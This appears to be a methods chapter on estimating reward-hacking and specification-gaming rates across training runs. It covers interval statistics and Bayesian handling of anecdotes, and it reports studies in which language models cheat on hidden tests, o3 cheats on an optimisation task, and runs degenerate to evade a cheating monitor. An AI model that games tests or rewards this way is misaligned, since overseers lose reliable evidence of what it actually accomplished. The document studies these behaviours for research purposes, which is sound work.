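The data have several levels. A configuration can have many seeds, and each seed gives one training run. A run can yield several agents, such as copies of a network saved at different stages of training or the members of an evolved population. Each agent can produce any number of rollouts.

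Suppose a researcher trains one boat, records 1,000 rollouts and finds the lagoon loop in 970 of them. This boat's looping rate is very probably between 96 and 98 percent. But one looping boat from one training run is compatible with anything from 2.5 to 100 percent of runs producing such a boat. Another thousand rollouts of the same boat would narrow only the first range. The 8 in 30 figure for a Q\*bert exploit also counts evaluation rollouts, not training runs.

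Counting several agents from one run doesn't show how often the exploit occurs across seeds. If step counting spreads through an Avida population of 3,600 organisms, thousands of them may carry it, but they can all have inherited it from one ancestor. Repeating a seed doesn't help either, because fully deterministic software will produce the same agent again. If the agent differs, something other than the seed is adding randomness. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined such sources of randomness one at a time.

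The loss of information can be calculated. Suppose there are *R* training runs with *m* rollouts each. Let τ² be the variance between runs in the agents' true exploit shares, and *v* the average variance of a single rollout's label within an agent. The variance of the overall average is

τ²/*R* + *v*/(*Rm*).

More rollouts per agent reduce only the second term. The same limit appears in the effective sample size, *Rm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between runs. If ten agents have 1,000 rollouts each and every agent exploits either always or never, ρ is 1 and the 10,000 rollouts are equivalent to ten independent observations. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 20.

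In *HACKTRACE*, a study of coding agents that cheat on tests, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a result with this problem. In one experiment, they trained a language model while penalising solutions that a simple text classifier flagged. Late in training, they tested each of seven runs six times on 60 programming problems, for about 2,500 attempts in total. On average, 19.8 percent of the passing solutions cheated, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.5 to 47.6 percent. They calculated the interval by resampling whole runs, and the cheating was concentrated in a few of them.

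A pooled rate also doesn't show how exploits are distributed across agents. A rate of 50 percent could mean that every agent exploits half the time, or that half the agents always do. Exploits could follow either of two patterns that Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) found in game scores in *Let's Play Again*. They trained agents on five Atari games with ten seeds per algorithm and recorded 100 games from each agent. With one algorithm on Q\*bert, the scores of individual agents had two peaks, so the same network sometimes did well and sometimes badly. The overall average, 2,425 points, was among the least common scores. In Space Invaders, two peaks appeared when the researchers pooled the agents.

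Clary and colleagues recommend recording many games from each trained agent, since this takes far less compute than training another. This is useful for describing an agent. To estimate a run-level rate, however, the researcher needs only enough rollouts to label each run reliably and should use the remaining compute to train with new seeds.

### How much the seed matters

Reinforcement learning researchers began to take seeds seriously around 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed so much that a reader could have taken them for different algorithms, and a statistical test gave *p* = 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that small samples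 can mislead but doesn't measure how often they do.

Using few seeds was normal at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did the team's own paper. Some researchers also reported only the best few of their runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions that several known codebases included a search for the best seed.

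Selecting runs by score is especially harmful when estimating an exploit rate, because exploits raise scores. If 5 runs out of 20 find an exploit and become the five top scorers, a paper that reports only the top five will suggest a rate of 100 percent instead of the actual 25 percent.

Even without selection, average scores are not much help in estimating how often an exploit occurs. Henderson and colleagues found that a simulated swimmer could earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing instead of swimming. The learning curve looked like success, and only the video showed otherwise. The best algorithm averaged 214 points, with a 95 percent interval from 141 to 287. Five mediocre runs could produce that average, and so could a few good runs mixed with some flailing ones. Someone has to label each run to find out how many ended in flailing.

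Henderson and colleagues suggested statistical methods for judging whether a sample of seeds is large enough, but did not recommend a fixed number. Five is still common in 2026, but some studies of reward hacking now use ten or more.

### From rollout labels to a run label

The researcher needs a rule that turns the labels of a run's rollouts into one label for the run. There are three common types:

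| Rule | A run counts as exploiting if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ever | Any rollout recorded during or after training contains the exploit | More rollouts mean more positive runs, including false ones |
| End of training | The final agent uses the exploit in at least a stated share of its rollouts, such as 10 percent | The result depends on when training stops |
| Majority | The final agent uses the exploit in more than half of its rollouts | Agents that use it less often don't count |

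The choice of rule depends on the claim. The "ever" rule suits the claim that an algorithm can find the exploit, since it counts a run that discovers the exploit and later abandons it. A claim that one run in ten ends with a looping boat needs a rule about the final agent. The majority rule fits if the claim is that the boat usually loops.

Labeling a run as exploiting if any rollout is ever flagged is risky because of false alarms. If the signature wrongly flags one honest rollout in 50, an honest run with 100 rollouts has an 87 percent chance of at least one flag. Requiring at least 8 flags reduces the chance of mislabeling that run to about one in a thousand. Alternatively, blind coders can check every flagged rollout before it decides a run's label.

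Every run should have the same number of rollouts, because a run with more rollouts has more chances to satisfy the "ever" rule. Undecidable rollouts can leave the majority rule without an answer, as when 45 of 100 rollouts contain the exploit and 15 are undecidable. The researcher should publish the counts of all three labels for every run so that readers can apply a different rule.

### Exact intervals

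Once each run is labeled, the estimated exploit rate is *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of runs with the exploit and *n* is the total number of runs. If the runs are independent and share a configuration, *k* follows a binomial distribution. If the runs span several configurations, *k*/*n* estimates the average rate across them.

The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, works badly with so few runs. For 0 exploits in 20 runs it has no width at all, and for 7 in 8 it extends above 100 percent. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. Its 95 percent limits are:

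- The lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more exploiting runs would occur 2.5 percent of the time.
- The upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer would occur 2.5 percent of the time.

When *k* is 0 the lower limit is 0, and when *k* equals *n* the upper limit is 100 percent. The method is called exact because its intervals contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. The coverage is often higher than that, so the intervals tend to be somewhat wide.

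The case of no exploits is easy to work out by hand. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the chance that *n* runs all miss an exploit with rate *p*, equal to 0.025 gives an upper limit of

*p* = 1 − 0.025<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

If the exploit appears in none of 20 runs, the upper limit of the exact two-sided 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is 16.8 percent, so the runs can't rule out an exploit that appears in one run in six. If the researcher decides in advance to report only an upper bound, a one-sided 95 percent interval lowers the limit to 13.9 percent.

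The same method applies to old reports that give a count. Step counting evolved in one Avida population out of 50, which gives an interval of 0.05 to 10.6 percent. If the true rate were at the upper end, step counting would fail to evolve in any of ten new populations about a third of the time. At the lower end, this would almost always happen.

Even a unanimous result leaves a wide interval when there are few runs. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a language model to replace digits according to given rules, using an automatic checker that checked only the last two digits. After training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. If these figures are averages over the five seeds in the paper's plots, no run can have exceeded 11 percent correct, so all five learned to hack. The interval for five out of five still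 starts at 48 percent. The wide interval matters little for this paper, which tests a theory of how hacking grows and uses a starting model trained partly on examples of the hack.

### How many runs to plan

A researcher who wants a good chance of seeing the exploit at least once can calculate the number of runs from the same formula. A 95 percent chance of seeing it means at most a 5 percent chance of missing it in every run:

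(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

Rounded up, this is 29 runs for an exploit that occurs in 10 percent of runs, 59 for 5 percent and 299 for 1 percent. For small rates, 3/*p* is a good approximation.

Here *p* should be the fraction of all runs that the researcher detects as exploiting. If the run-level rule catches 70 percent of exploiting runs, a true rate of 10 percent becomes a detectable rate of 7 percent, and the number of runs needed rises from 29 to 42.

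Other goals need more runs. After 29 runs without the exploit, the upper end of the two-sided interval is still 11.9 percent, and it takes 36 such runs to bring it below 10 percent. Measuring a rate near 10 percent to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 runs. That many may be practical for evolved creatures on a modern computer but seldom is for a large language model, so the researcher may have to settle for testing whether the exploit is common.

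The researcher should fix the number of runs beforehand. Someone who keeps adding runs until the first exploit appears, and then reports one out of *n*, will overestimate the rate on average. If the true rate is 10 percent, such reports would average about 26 percent, because exploits found on the first or second run count as rates of 100 or 50 percent.

### Runs that collapse

Some training runs end with an agent that can do neither the task nor the exploit. Jiang and colleagues' work is a useful example because they publish the outcome of every seed.

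Jiang and colleagues rebuilt a programming environment from an earlier paper. Each problem shows the model one test and hides the others. The model earns a reward for passing the visible test, minus a small penalty for long code, so it can earn the reward without solving the problem. The researchers trained the language model Qwen3.5-4B for 120 steps with each of ten seeds and tested the resulting models on 60 new problems.

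They called a run collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5 percent of the problems. Otherwise, they subtracted the share of problems on which it passed all tests from the share on which it passed the visible one. A gap above 0.3 made the run "hacking", and a smaller gap made it "alive and honest". They had a good reason to separate out collapsed runs. In one setting, the model stopped solving anything and passed neither kind of test, so a rule based on the gap alone classified it as honest.

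Seven of the ten runs ended up hacking, two collapsed and one counted as honest. The exploit rate depends on what happens to the collapsed runs:

| Question | Count | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| How often does training end in hacking? | 7 of 10 | 35 to 93 percent |
| How often does a run that doesn't collapse end in hacking? | 7 of 8 | 47 to 100 percent |
| How often does training end in hacking or collapse? | 9 of 10 | 55 to 100 percent |

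The first should normally be the main result of a rerun, because collapse is one of the configuration's outcomes. The second can be more informative when the researcher suspects that the rebuild causes collapses that didn't occur in the original experiment. A researcher who chooses between them after seeing the results can move the estimate by almost 18 points, so the report should give both.

The honest run passed the visible test on only 5 of the 60 problems, and all five programs failed the hidden tests. Its gap was small because it passed so few tests of any kind. With a collapse threshold of 10 percent instead of 5, it would have counted as a third collapsed run, and the second rate would have been 7 out of 7.

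*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), defines a hacked run differently. They consider a model to be reward hacking at a given step if its responses that exploit the loophole outnumber its correct ones. They also count a run as hacked if it has degenerated, meaning its share of correct answers is less than half what it was before training. By this definition, all ten runs above are hacked, provided the honest run's five failing programs count as exploits. The interval then starts at 69 percent.

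Wong and colleagues include degenerated runs because they regard degeneration as a way of hacking the monitor that penalises cheating. That reason doesn't apply to a rerun without a monitor. A boat that has learned only to sit still has not gamed the score, and counting it as an exploiter would treat a failure caused by a badly chosen learning rate as evidence for the anecdote.

Two definitions can also give the same rate while counting different runs. Jiang and colleagues trained another ten seeds with a penalty for solutions that a detector judged dishonest. Two hacked, one collapsed and seven were honest. One of the two hacking runs solved 21 problems properly and passed only the visible test on another 20, and its gap of 0.33 was just over the threshold. Wong and colleagues' definition would exclude this run, because its exploits didn't outnumber its correct answers, but would include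 the collapsed one, so the rate would again be 2 out of 10.

Collapsed runs also affect comparisons between conditions. With the penalty, hacking fell from 7 runs to 2 (*p* of about 0.07 by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts), and honest runs rose from 1 to 7 (*p* of about 0.02). Someone comparing an original environment with a patched one should decide in advance which outcome to compare.

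A collapse isn't always permanent. In a longer experiment by Jiang and colleagues, one run produced no program on any of its 60 test problems at step 120. By step 240 it produced honest solutions that passed the visible tests on 17 percent of the problems, and by step 360 on 20 percent. The researcher should therefore fix the training length in advance and extend collapsed runs only if all the others are extended too.

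A researcher can replace a run lost to a technical fault with a new seed if the fault is unrelated to the exploit. A power cut that stops a run at random doesn't bias the rate, but a simulator that crashes whenever a creature exploits a collision bug would remove the runs in which the exploit occurred. Existing records can help to tell these cases apart. Jiang and colleagues lacked test results for 5 of the 16 seeds in one experiment, mainly because they had launched the first runs before adding the tests. They compared the training records and found that cheating made up a similar share of passing solutions in the runs without test results (2.2 percent) and in the others (2.9 percent).

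## When the original number of runs is unknown

Calculating an interval for an exploit rate requires the number of runs. The researcher knows this number for the rerun, but hardly any anecdote gives it for the original experiment. The researcher shouldn't count the story as one success in one run, because people tell such stories only when the exploit has occurred.

Let *p* be the exploit rate per training run and *N* the unknown number of original runs. The chance that at least one of them contains the exploit is

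1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

This is the likelihood of the report, meaning the probability that a story would arise for given values of *p* and *N*. Very different pairs of values can make it 50 percent:

| Original runs (*N*) | Rate at which a story had an even chance of arising | Chance that 20 new runs all miss the exploit at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | About one in a million |
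| 10 | 6.7 percent | 25 percent |
| 100 | 0.7 percent | 87 percent |

Suppose a rerun of 20 seeds finds nothing. If the original experimenters ran once, the even-chance rate is 50 percent, which is no longer believable after the rerun. If they ran a hundred times, the even-chance rate is so low that an empty rerun is the expected result.

### Why the story can't separate the two

The rates in the table are reference points, not estimates. For any *N*, the likelihood increases with *p*, so the rate that best fits an anecdote with no other details is always 100 percent.

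When *p* is small, the likelihood is close to 1 − e<sup>−*Np*</sup>, which depends only on the product *Np*. Halving the rate and doubling the number of runs leaves it almost unchanged. Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable, because different pairs of values can fit the data equally well.

The original number of runs is hard to estimate even from many counts of successes, and an anecdote establishes only that there was at least one success. In *Posterior consistency for n in the binomial (n, p) problem*, Schneider, Schmidt-Hieber and colleagues (2018) consider a researcher who has many such counts, all from experiments with the same unknown number of runs. In 1941 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested using the largest count as the estimate of that number. This works with enough experiments, but if each had ten runs and the exploit rate were 10 percent, it would take more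 than 400 experiments to have an even chance of seeing a count as high as five. As the rate falls and the number of runs grows, different combinations of the two become indistinguishable, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that reasonable estimates in such cases need further information about one or the other.

Some anecdotes also indicate how many runs showed the behavior. In the retelling of the Avida step counter, "in one run" can mean exactly one. If so, the likelihood of a per-run rate *p* is *Np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>, which peaks at *p* = 1/*N*. That rules out a rate near 100 percent if there were several runs, but it gives no figure until someone finds *N*.

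Occasionally the story includes *N*. Lehman and colleagues describe Tierra, a system of self-copying programs that Tom Ray built in 1990. Ray expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but parasites and other complex interactions appeared the first time the system ran without crashing. This is better evidence about a rate than most exploit stories provide, although it isn't an exploit itself. One success in one completed run puts any rate below 2.5 percent outside the usual 95 percent confidence interval, whereas one success in an unknown number of runs rules out no positive rate.

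### Combining the story with an empty rerun

A Bayesian calculation can use the story and the rerun together. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the researcher believes about *p* before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data to get the posterior. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible, and a rerun that finds the exploit in 0 of 20 runs, the posterior is proportional to

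(1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup> × [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>].

The first factor comes from the rerun and the second from the story. Integrating gives a posterior mean of

1 − 21(21 + *N*) / [22(22 + *N*)].

| Assumption about the original | Posterior mean of *p* | 95 percent probability that *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| *N* = 1 | 8.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| *N* = 10 | 7.5 percent | 17.4 percent |
| *N* = 100 | 5.3 percent | 14.1 percent |
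| Report ignored | 4.5 percent | 13.3 percent |

If the original number of runs, *N*, was 1, the story counts as one more run in which the exploit occurred. That is its maximum weight, and the weight falls as *N* grows, because a large enough experiment would have produced such a story at almost any exploit rate. With a hundred original runs, the report raises the estimated rate by less than one percentage point.

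The prior matters about as much as *N* does. A uniform prior has a mean of 50 percent, which is high for a behaviour that surprised the people who built the environment. A more sceptical prior, proportional to (1 − *p*)<sup>9</sup>, has a mean of about 9 percent and is equivalent to adding nine runs without the behaviour. It lowers the four posterior means to 6.3, 5.6, 4.0 and 3.2 percent.

A researcher who can't choose between values of *N* can average over them. Giving 1, 10 and 100 equal weight beforehand gives a posterior mean of 6.1 percent. The empty rerun also shifts the weights to about 4, 27 and 69 percent, because it suggests a low rate, and a low rate makes it more likely that the original experimenters needed many runs to see the behavior they reported. Most of that shift depends on which values of *N* the researcher allowed, so the researcher shouldn't treat it as a finding about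 the original laboratory.

Knowing the number of successes as well changes the estimate a lot. Grabowski and colleagues found step counting in exactly one of 50 populations. Adding 20 new populations without it, under the same settings and a uniform prior, gives a posterior mean of 2.8 percent. If we knew only that at least one of the 50 original populations had shown step counting, the posterior mean would be 5.9 percent.

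### What the formula assumes

The likelihood assumes that the runs were independent and shared a configuration, and that the experimenters reported the exploit whenever it occurred. Laboratories often violate all three assumptions.

Runs are not independent when one starts from the results of another. Sims sometimes used creatures from one evolution to start a second, and a second run that begins with fallers will probably end with them. If a hundred runs belonged to ten families, and all members of a family ended the same way, the correct *N* would be 10, and the even-chance rate would be 6.7 percent instead of 0.7 percent.

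Configurations differ because experimenters change their settings as they go. If run *i* had its own rate *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the chance that at least one run produces the exploit is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>). One run at 50 percent and 99 runs at zero would give the same even chance as a hundred runs at 0.7 percent. A rerun of the one productive configuration would then find the exploit half the time, and a rerun of any other would never find it. Anyone who copies the settings in the published paper runs a serious risk of rerunning an unproductive configuration, because the experimenters may have chosen those settings to prevent the exploit.

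The formula also treats *N* as fixed in advance. Someone who keeps starting new runs until something odd happens will eventually have a story at any rate above zero, so the story alone is not evidence of how high that rate is. The number of runs before the first exploit would be informative, but the story doesn't include it.

Experimenters may overlook an exploit, particularly if they only look at fitness curves, or they may notice it and not mention it. If they notice and report it in a share *r* of the runs in which it occurs, the likelihood of at least one report becomes 1 − (1 − *rp*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With *N* = 100 and *r* = 10 percent, the value of *p* that gives an even chance of a report rises from 0.7 to about 7 percent.

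The exploit rate and the reporting rate are another pair of quantities that the data can't separate. In *On the Bayesian analysis of a non-identifiable Binomial model*, Marchand (2026) analyses observations that count as successes only when two independent events both happen, here the exploit and the report. More observations determine the product of the two probabilities but not each probability separately. If one run in a hundred leads to a report, Marchand's formula with uniform priors on both probabilities gives an expected exploit rate of about 21 percent. The true rate could still be anywhere from 1 percent, with every case reported, to 100 percent, with one case in a hundred reported. Checking a random sample of old rollouts for exploits the experimenters missed would narrow this range.

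A story can also be wrong. An experimenter may misread a clip, or someone retelling the story may describe an ordinary failure as an exploit. If there is a small chance of such an error, the story is compatible even with *p* = 0. Tracing it to a first-hand account with a video removes most of the doubt.

### Putting limits on *N*

An upper limit on *N* puts a floor under *p*. The researcher can exclude every rate at which the story would have had less than a 5 percent chance of arising, which leaves

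*p* ≥ 1 − 0.95<sup>1/*N*</sup>.

The floor on the exploit rate is 5 percent for one original run, 0.5 percent for ten and 0.05 percent for a hundred. Limiting the number of runs, *N*, can't set a ceiling, because a rate of 100 percent is consistent with the anecdote for any *N*. The ceiling has to come from the rerun, or from a statement that other original runs lacked the exploit.

The computing time for one run is roughly the population size times the number of generations times the seconds per evaluation, divided by the number of processors. Sims typically bred 300 creatures at a time and tested each for about ten simulated seconds, with most tests running in nearly real time. One hundred generations would take 300,000 seconds of testing. Divided among the 31 processors that ran the tests on his 32-processor machine, that is 2.7 hours, close to the three hours that such an evolution actually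 took. His shortest evolutions had 50 generations, so the machine could have completed about 16 a day. If he had run it around the clock for a month before he closed the falling loophole, he could have done about 480 runs.

The month is an assumption, and the real number of runs was probably far smaller, since the machine also had to handle swimming and jumping. But an upper limit should be generous. At 480 runs, the floor under *p* is only 0.01 percent, and the even-chance rate is 0.14 percent. Computing time is therefore most informative when each run took a long time. An experiment that occupied the laboratory's only suitable computer for two weeks at a time can't have had a hundred runs in a year.

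Authors often state the number of replicates for their main result, and the run with the exploit may have been one of them. Grabowski and colleagues report 50 populations but also mention further experiments with other environments. Whether these count toward *N* depends on the claim. *N* is 50 for the rate under the published settings, but a broader claim, such as that step counting evolves in trail-following experiments in general, also has to include the other populations, which lowers the rate implied by the single success.

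A folder of old logs gives at least a lower limit on the number of runs, and run numbers in the file names can raise that limit. If three surviving logs are numbered 4, 19 and 37, there were at least 37 runs. If the experimenters numbered their runs from 1 and the three logs survived by chance, a standard estimate of the total is the largest number plus the average gap below it, or 37 + 37/3 − 1, which is about 48. But people tend to keep interesting runs, and they sometimes restart the numbering after fixing a bug.

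Few authors remember how many runs they did years ago, but they may remember whether a run took an hour or a weekend, when they first noticed the behaviour, and whether they had a deadline. The researcher should ask for a range instead of a single number, and should ask before mentioning the rerun's result, because an author who hears that the behaviour didn't appear in any of 20 seeds has a reason to remember more attempts.

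These sources will seldom agree on one value of *N*, so the researcher can do the calculation with both the highest and lowest plausible values and report both results.

### Selection by collectors

Most readers see an experimenter's story only if a collector also picks it, as Lehman and colleagues picked 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. This second selection doesn't lower the estimate of *p* further if the collector would choose a particular story with some fixed probability *c*, whatever the exploit rate. The likelihood then becomes *c* × [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>], and *c* cancels when the researcher calculates the posterior. The estimate is therefore the same even if the collector picked the story because it was funny or had a good video.

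Selection matters when an anecdote's chance of being chosen depends on the exploit's rate, *p*. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and an exploit that appears in every run soon stops being surprising. If the chance of being chosen were proportional to 1 − *p*, selection would have the same effect as one more run without the exploit. A stronger preference for rare exploits would have the effect of several such runs.

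The larger effect is on the prior. Collectors draw from many experiments, most of which have loopholes that agents almost never find. If 1,000 projects each did 20 runs, and each project had one exploit that occurred on average once in 1,000 runs, about 20 projects would still produce a story. A collector could fill most of a paper with these stories, and a researcher who reran any of the experiments with 20 seeds would not see the exploit 98 percent of the time. Someone who takes an anecdote from a list should therefore use a prior that puts much more weight on low rates than a uniform prior does.

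Drug regulators have the same problem with reports of side effects. The US regulator, the FDA, collects them from patients, health workers and companies, and moved them to a new database called AEMS in March 2026. Its public page warns that nobody can use the reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. The FDA's guidance on the previous database explained that many cases go unreported, and that publicity and a drug's time on the market affect which ones people report. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* adds that a common product may collect more reports simply because more people use it. Similarly, a popular benchmark such as the Atari games may supply more stories than an obscure simulator even if agents exploit it less often.

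A drug regulator can use sales and prescriptions to get a rough denominator, the number of people who took a drug, but nobody keeps an equivalent record for training runs.

### Small telescopes

In psychology, Simonsohn (2015, *Small telescopes*) proposes judging a replication by whether its results are consistent with an effect big enough for the original study to have detected. The name comes from an analogy with astronomy. If someone with a small telescope reports a planet and a large telescope finds nothing, something may still be there, but it is too faint for the small telescope to have shown it.

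FORRT's *Execution of Replications* explains that the benchmark is the effect that the original study had only a 33 percent chance of detecting. The replication counts as a failure if it shows that the true effect is smaller than this. A non-significant result alone isn't enough. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes an original study with 99 participants that reported a difference of 2.14 standard deviations between groups. The replication had 14 participants and found a difference of 0.26, with a confidence interval that reached 1.14. The original study would have detected an effect of 1.14 more than 99 percent of the time, so the replication is inconclusive.

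An empty rerun of 20 seeds may be inconclusive for the same reason, and the method can be adapted to find out. The benchmark becomes the exploit rate at which the original experimenters had a one-in-three chance of seeing the exploit at all:

*p* = 1 − (2/3)<sup>1/*N*</sup>.

The benchmark rate is 33 percent for one original run, 4 percent for ten and 0.4 percent for a hundred. A rerun of *n* seeds that finds nothing excludes, with 95 percent one-sided confidence, rates above 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. This bound falls below the benchmark only if *n* is at least ln(0.05)/ln(2/3), or about 7.4, times *N*, the number of original runs. The rerun therefore needs 8 empty runs if the original had one run, 74 if it had ten and 739 if it had a hundred. Twenty are enough only if the original had one or two.

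Simonsohn's rule of thumb for psychology, which Data Colada gives as 2.5 times the original sample, calls for too few runs here. If the original had ten runs, the rerun would have 25, and 25 runs without specification gaming would still be consistent with a rate as high as 11 percent.

FORRT notes that, for a given test and significance level, calculating the benchmark requires only the original sample size. A psychology paper states how many people took part. For an anecdote, the researcher has to assume *N*, and the verdict is only as reliable as that assumption. With 20 empty runs, the result is inconclusive if the researcher assumes three original runs, but a failure if they assume two.

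Failing this standard still wouldn't contradict the claim that the exploit occurred once. If a rerun puts the rate far below the benchmark, the original experimenters may have been lucky, forgotten how many runs they did, or used settings that made the exploit much more common.

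## When the original hyperparameters are unknown

Most anecdotes omit the experiment's settings and number of runs. The settings matter because the exploit rate depends on them. Agents may exploit the same simulator bug in most training runs under one set of hyperparameters and in none under another.

*On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that some agents trained on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that earns reward for speed, learned to cartwheel continuously instead of running. A few went so fast that the numbers in the physics simulator overflowed and the simulation broke.

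Their algorithm learned a model of the physics and used it to plan the cheetah's movements. The method they used to tune the planner's settings affected whether the agents rolled. Population-based training runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best, often with altered settings. With this method, a few agents learned to roll. A variant that also brought back successful agents from earlier in training produced fast runners but no rollers. Zhang and colleagues explain that a cheetah has to fall over before it can learn to roll, and that the variant kept replacing the ones that fell. Few people retelling the story would mention the tuning method.

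The size of an agent's network can also affect whether it finds an exploit. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed reward functions in four environments. In one environment, the agent controlled some of the cars on a motorway and earned reward for high average speed, while the designers wanted short journeys. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic. Those with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, which kept the main road fast but left the passengers in those cars stuck. Four of the nine reward functions produced such a sudden change in behaviour as networks grew. A rerun with a network below the size at which behaviour changes could therefore miss an exploit that the original agent found.

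Minor settings also affect results. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, varied hyperparameters one at a time across several algorithms and tasks. The worst value scored within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters usually mattered most, but which ones depended on the task, so a researcher can't assume that a missing setting is harmless. The study measured scores rather than exploits, but an agent that never learns to move well won't find an exploit that requires skilled movement.

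### Settings that change a language model's exploit rate

For language models, the relevant settings include how developers trained the model and how the user worded the task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Across eight test settings, this training raised the average exploit rate per rollout by 32 to 170 percent. These are relative increases, so a rate of 10 percent would become between 13 and 27 percent. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already been trained on other models' written reasoning.

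The increase also varied by task, averaging 43 percent in the non-coding settings and 301 percent in the coding ones. Some of the increase may come from greater skill, since the earlier models often made too little progress on a data-entry task to have a chance to cheat.

One sentence in a prompt can greatly change how often a model cheats. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 often cheated when asked to speed up a program that trains a language model. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a participant's one-week rerun, in which o3 cheated in 10 of 10 attempts. After the participant added a sentence saying that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in 3 of 10. A different sentence, which told o3 to train its own model instead of copying the reference one, made no difference.

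The two rates very probably differ, with 95 percent intervals of 69 to 100 percent and 7 to 65 percent, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A single language model judged every attempt, and its prompt included the task text, so the judging was probably not blind to the warning. The participant also used a ported version of METR's tasks. Even so, someone who read a retelling that left out the prompt could expect either result.

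### Building a reference distribution

When the original configuration is unknown, the researcher can write down a reference distribution, which is a set of plausible configurations with a weight for each. The weights express how likely the original experimenters were to have used each one. Evidence can come from three places:

- the default settings of software from the period, since today's defaults may differ;
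- other papers that the same authors wrote at about the same time;
- surviving code, including versions written for related experiments.

If configuration *c* has weight *w*<sub>*c*</sub> and exploit rate *p*<sub>*c*</sub> per training run, the average rate over the distribution is

*P* = Σ *w*<sub>*c*</sub> *p*<sub>*c*</sub>.

The researcher should report this average together with the rate in each part of the distribution. The table below does this for CoastRunners, using invented weights and results. It's unclear from OpenAI's report whether the boat's agent used A3C and whether it began by imitating people, so the table includes both possibilities for each.

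| Part of the distribution | Weight | Training runs | Runs ending in a looping boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, no imitation | 40 percent | 24 | 2 |
| A3C after imitation | 20 percent | 12 | 0 |
| Deep Q-learning, no imitation | 30 percent | 18 | 9 |
| Deep Q-learning after imitation | 10 percent | 6 | 0 |

The average rate is 11 in 60, or about 18 percent. A reader who thinks that OpenAI almost certainly used A3C might prefer weights of 60, 30, 7 and 3 percent, which would lower the average to 8.5 percent. This recalculation requires the separate counts, which also show that the smallest part provides little evidence, since 0 exploits in 6 runs is compatible with a rate as high as 46 percent.

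Each part still needs values for its numerical settings. Zhang and colleagues' random search is a useful model for drawing them. They sampled 40 configurations from published ranges, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.04 on a logarithmic scale, which makes each tenfold range equally likely. On a linear scale, nearly 98 percent of the draws would have been above their default of 0.001. But a range used for tuning is usually too wide for a reference distribution. Most of the model-training settings they sampled at random for HalfCheetah produced almost no useful behaviour, and few experimenters would have kept them.

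Very different sets of configurations can have similar average exploit rates. If 1 configuration in 10 yields the exploit in 60 percent of runs and the rest never do, the average is 6 percent, although no configuration has that rate. In their motorway task with the speed reward, Pan and colleagues could clearly label 23 agents, of which 7 were problematic. The 23 agents differed in network size, so the share of problematic ones depends partly on which sizes the researchers trained.

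The 6 percent average is the rate that someone would expect to see if they picked plausible settings without knowing the story. It doesn't estimate the rate in the original laboratory. If the story in the example above is true, the original experimenters must have used one of the productive configurations, and their rate was 60 percent. More generally, if a story is true, configurations with high exploit rates are more likely to be the original ones. This reasoning assumes the story is true, so it can't also be evidence for the story.

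### What missing code costs

Surviving code can narrow the reference distribution to a handful of configurations. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues provide some evidence of how much having the code helps. They selected 30 highly cited AI papers and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each one whose data they could get. They at least partly reproduced 86 percent of the papers that shared code and data, but only 33 percent of those that shared data alone.

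The percentages come from 6 of 7 papers and 5 of 15. The comparison leaves out the other eight papers because the team couldn't get the materials. The gap is wider if only complete successes count, at 5 of 7 and 1 of 15. Authors who share code may also write clearer papers or run simpler experiments, so code may not explain the whole difference.

Missing hyperparameters were a problem in six papers, but in Gundersen and colleagues' statistical model they were not associated with failure, unlike mismatched datasets. This may be because a broad conclusion, such as one method outperforming another, can still hold when the settings change. An exploit that requires a cheetah to fall over at the right stage of training may be less likely to recur under different settings.

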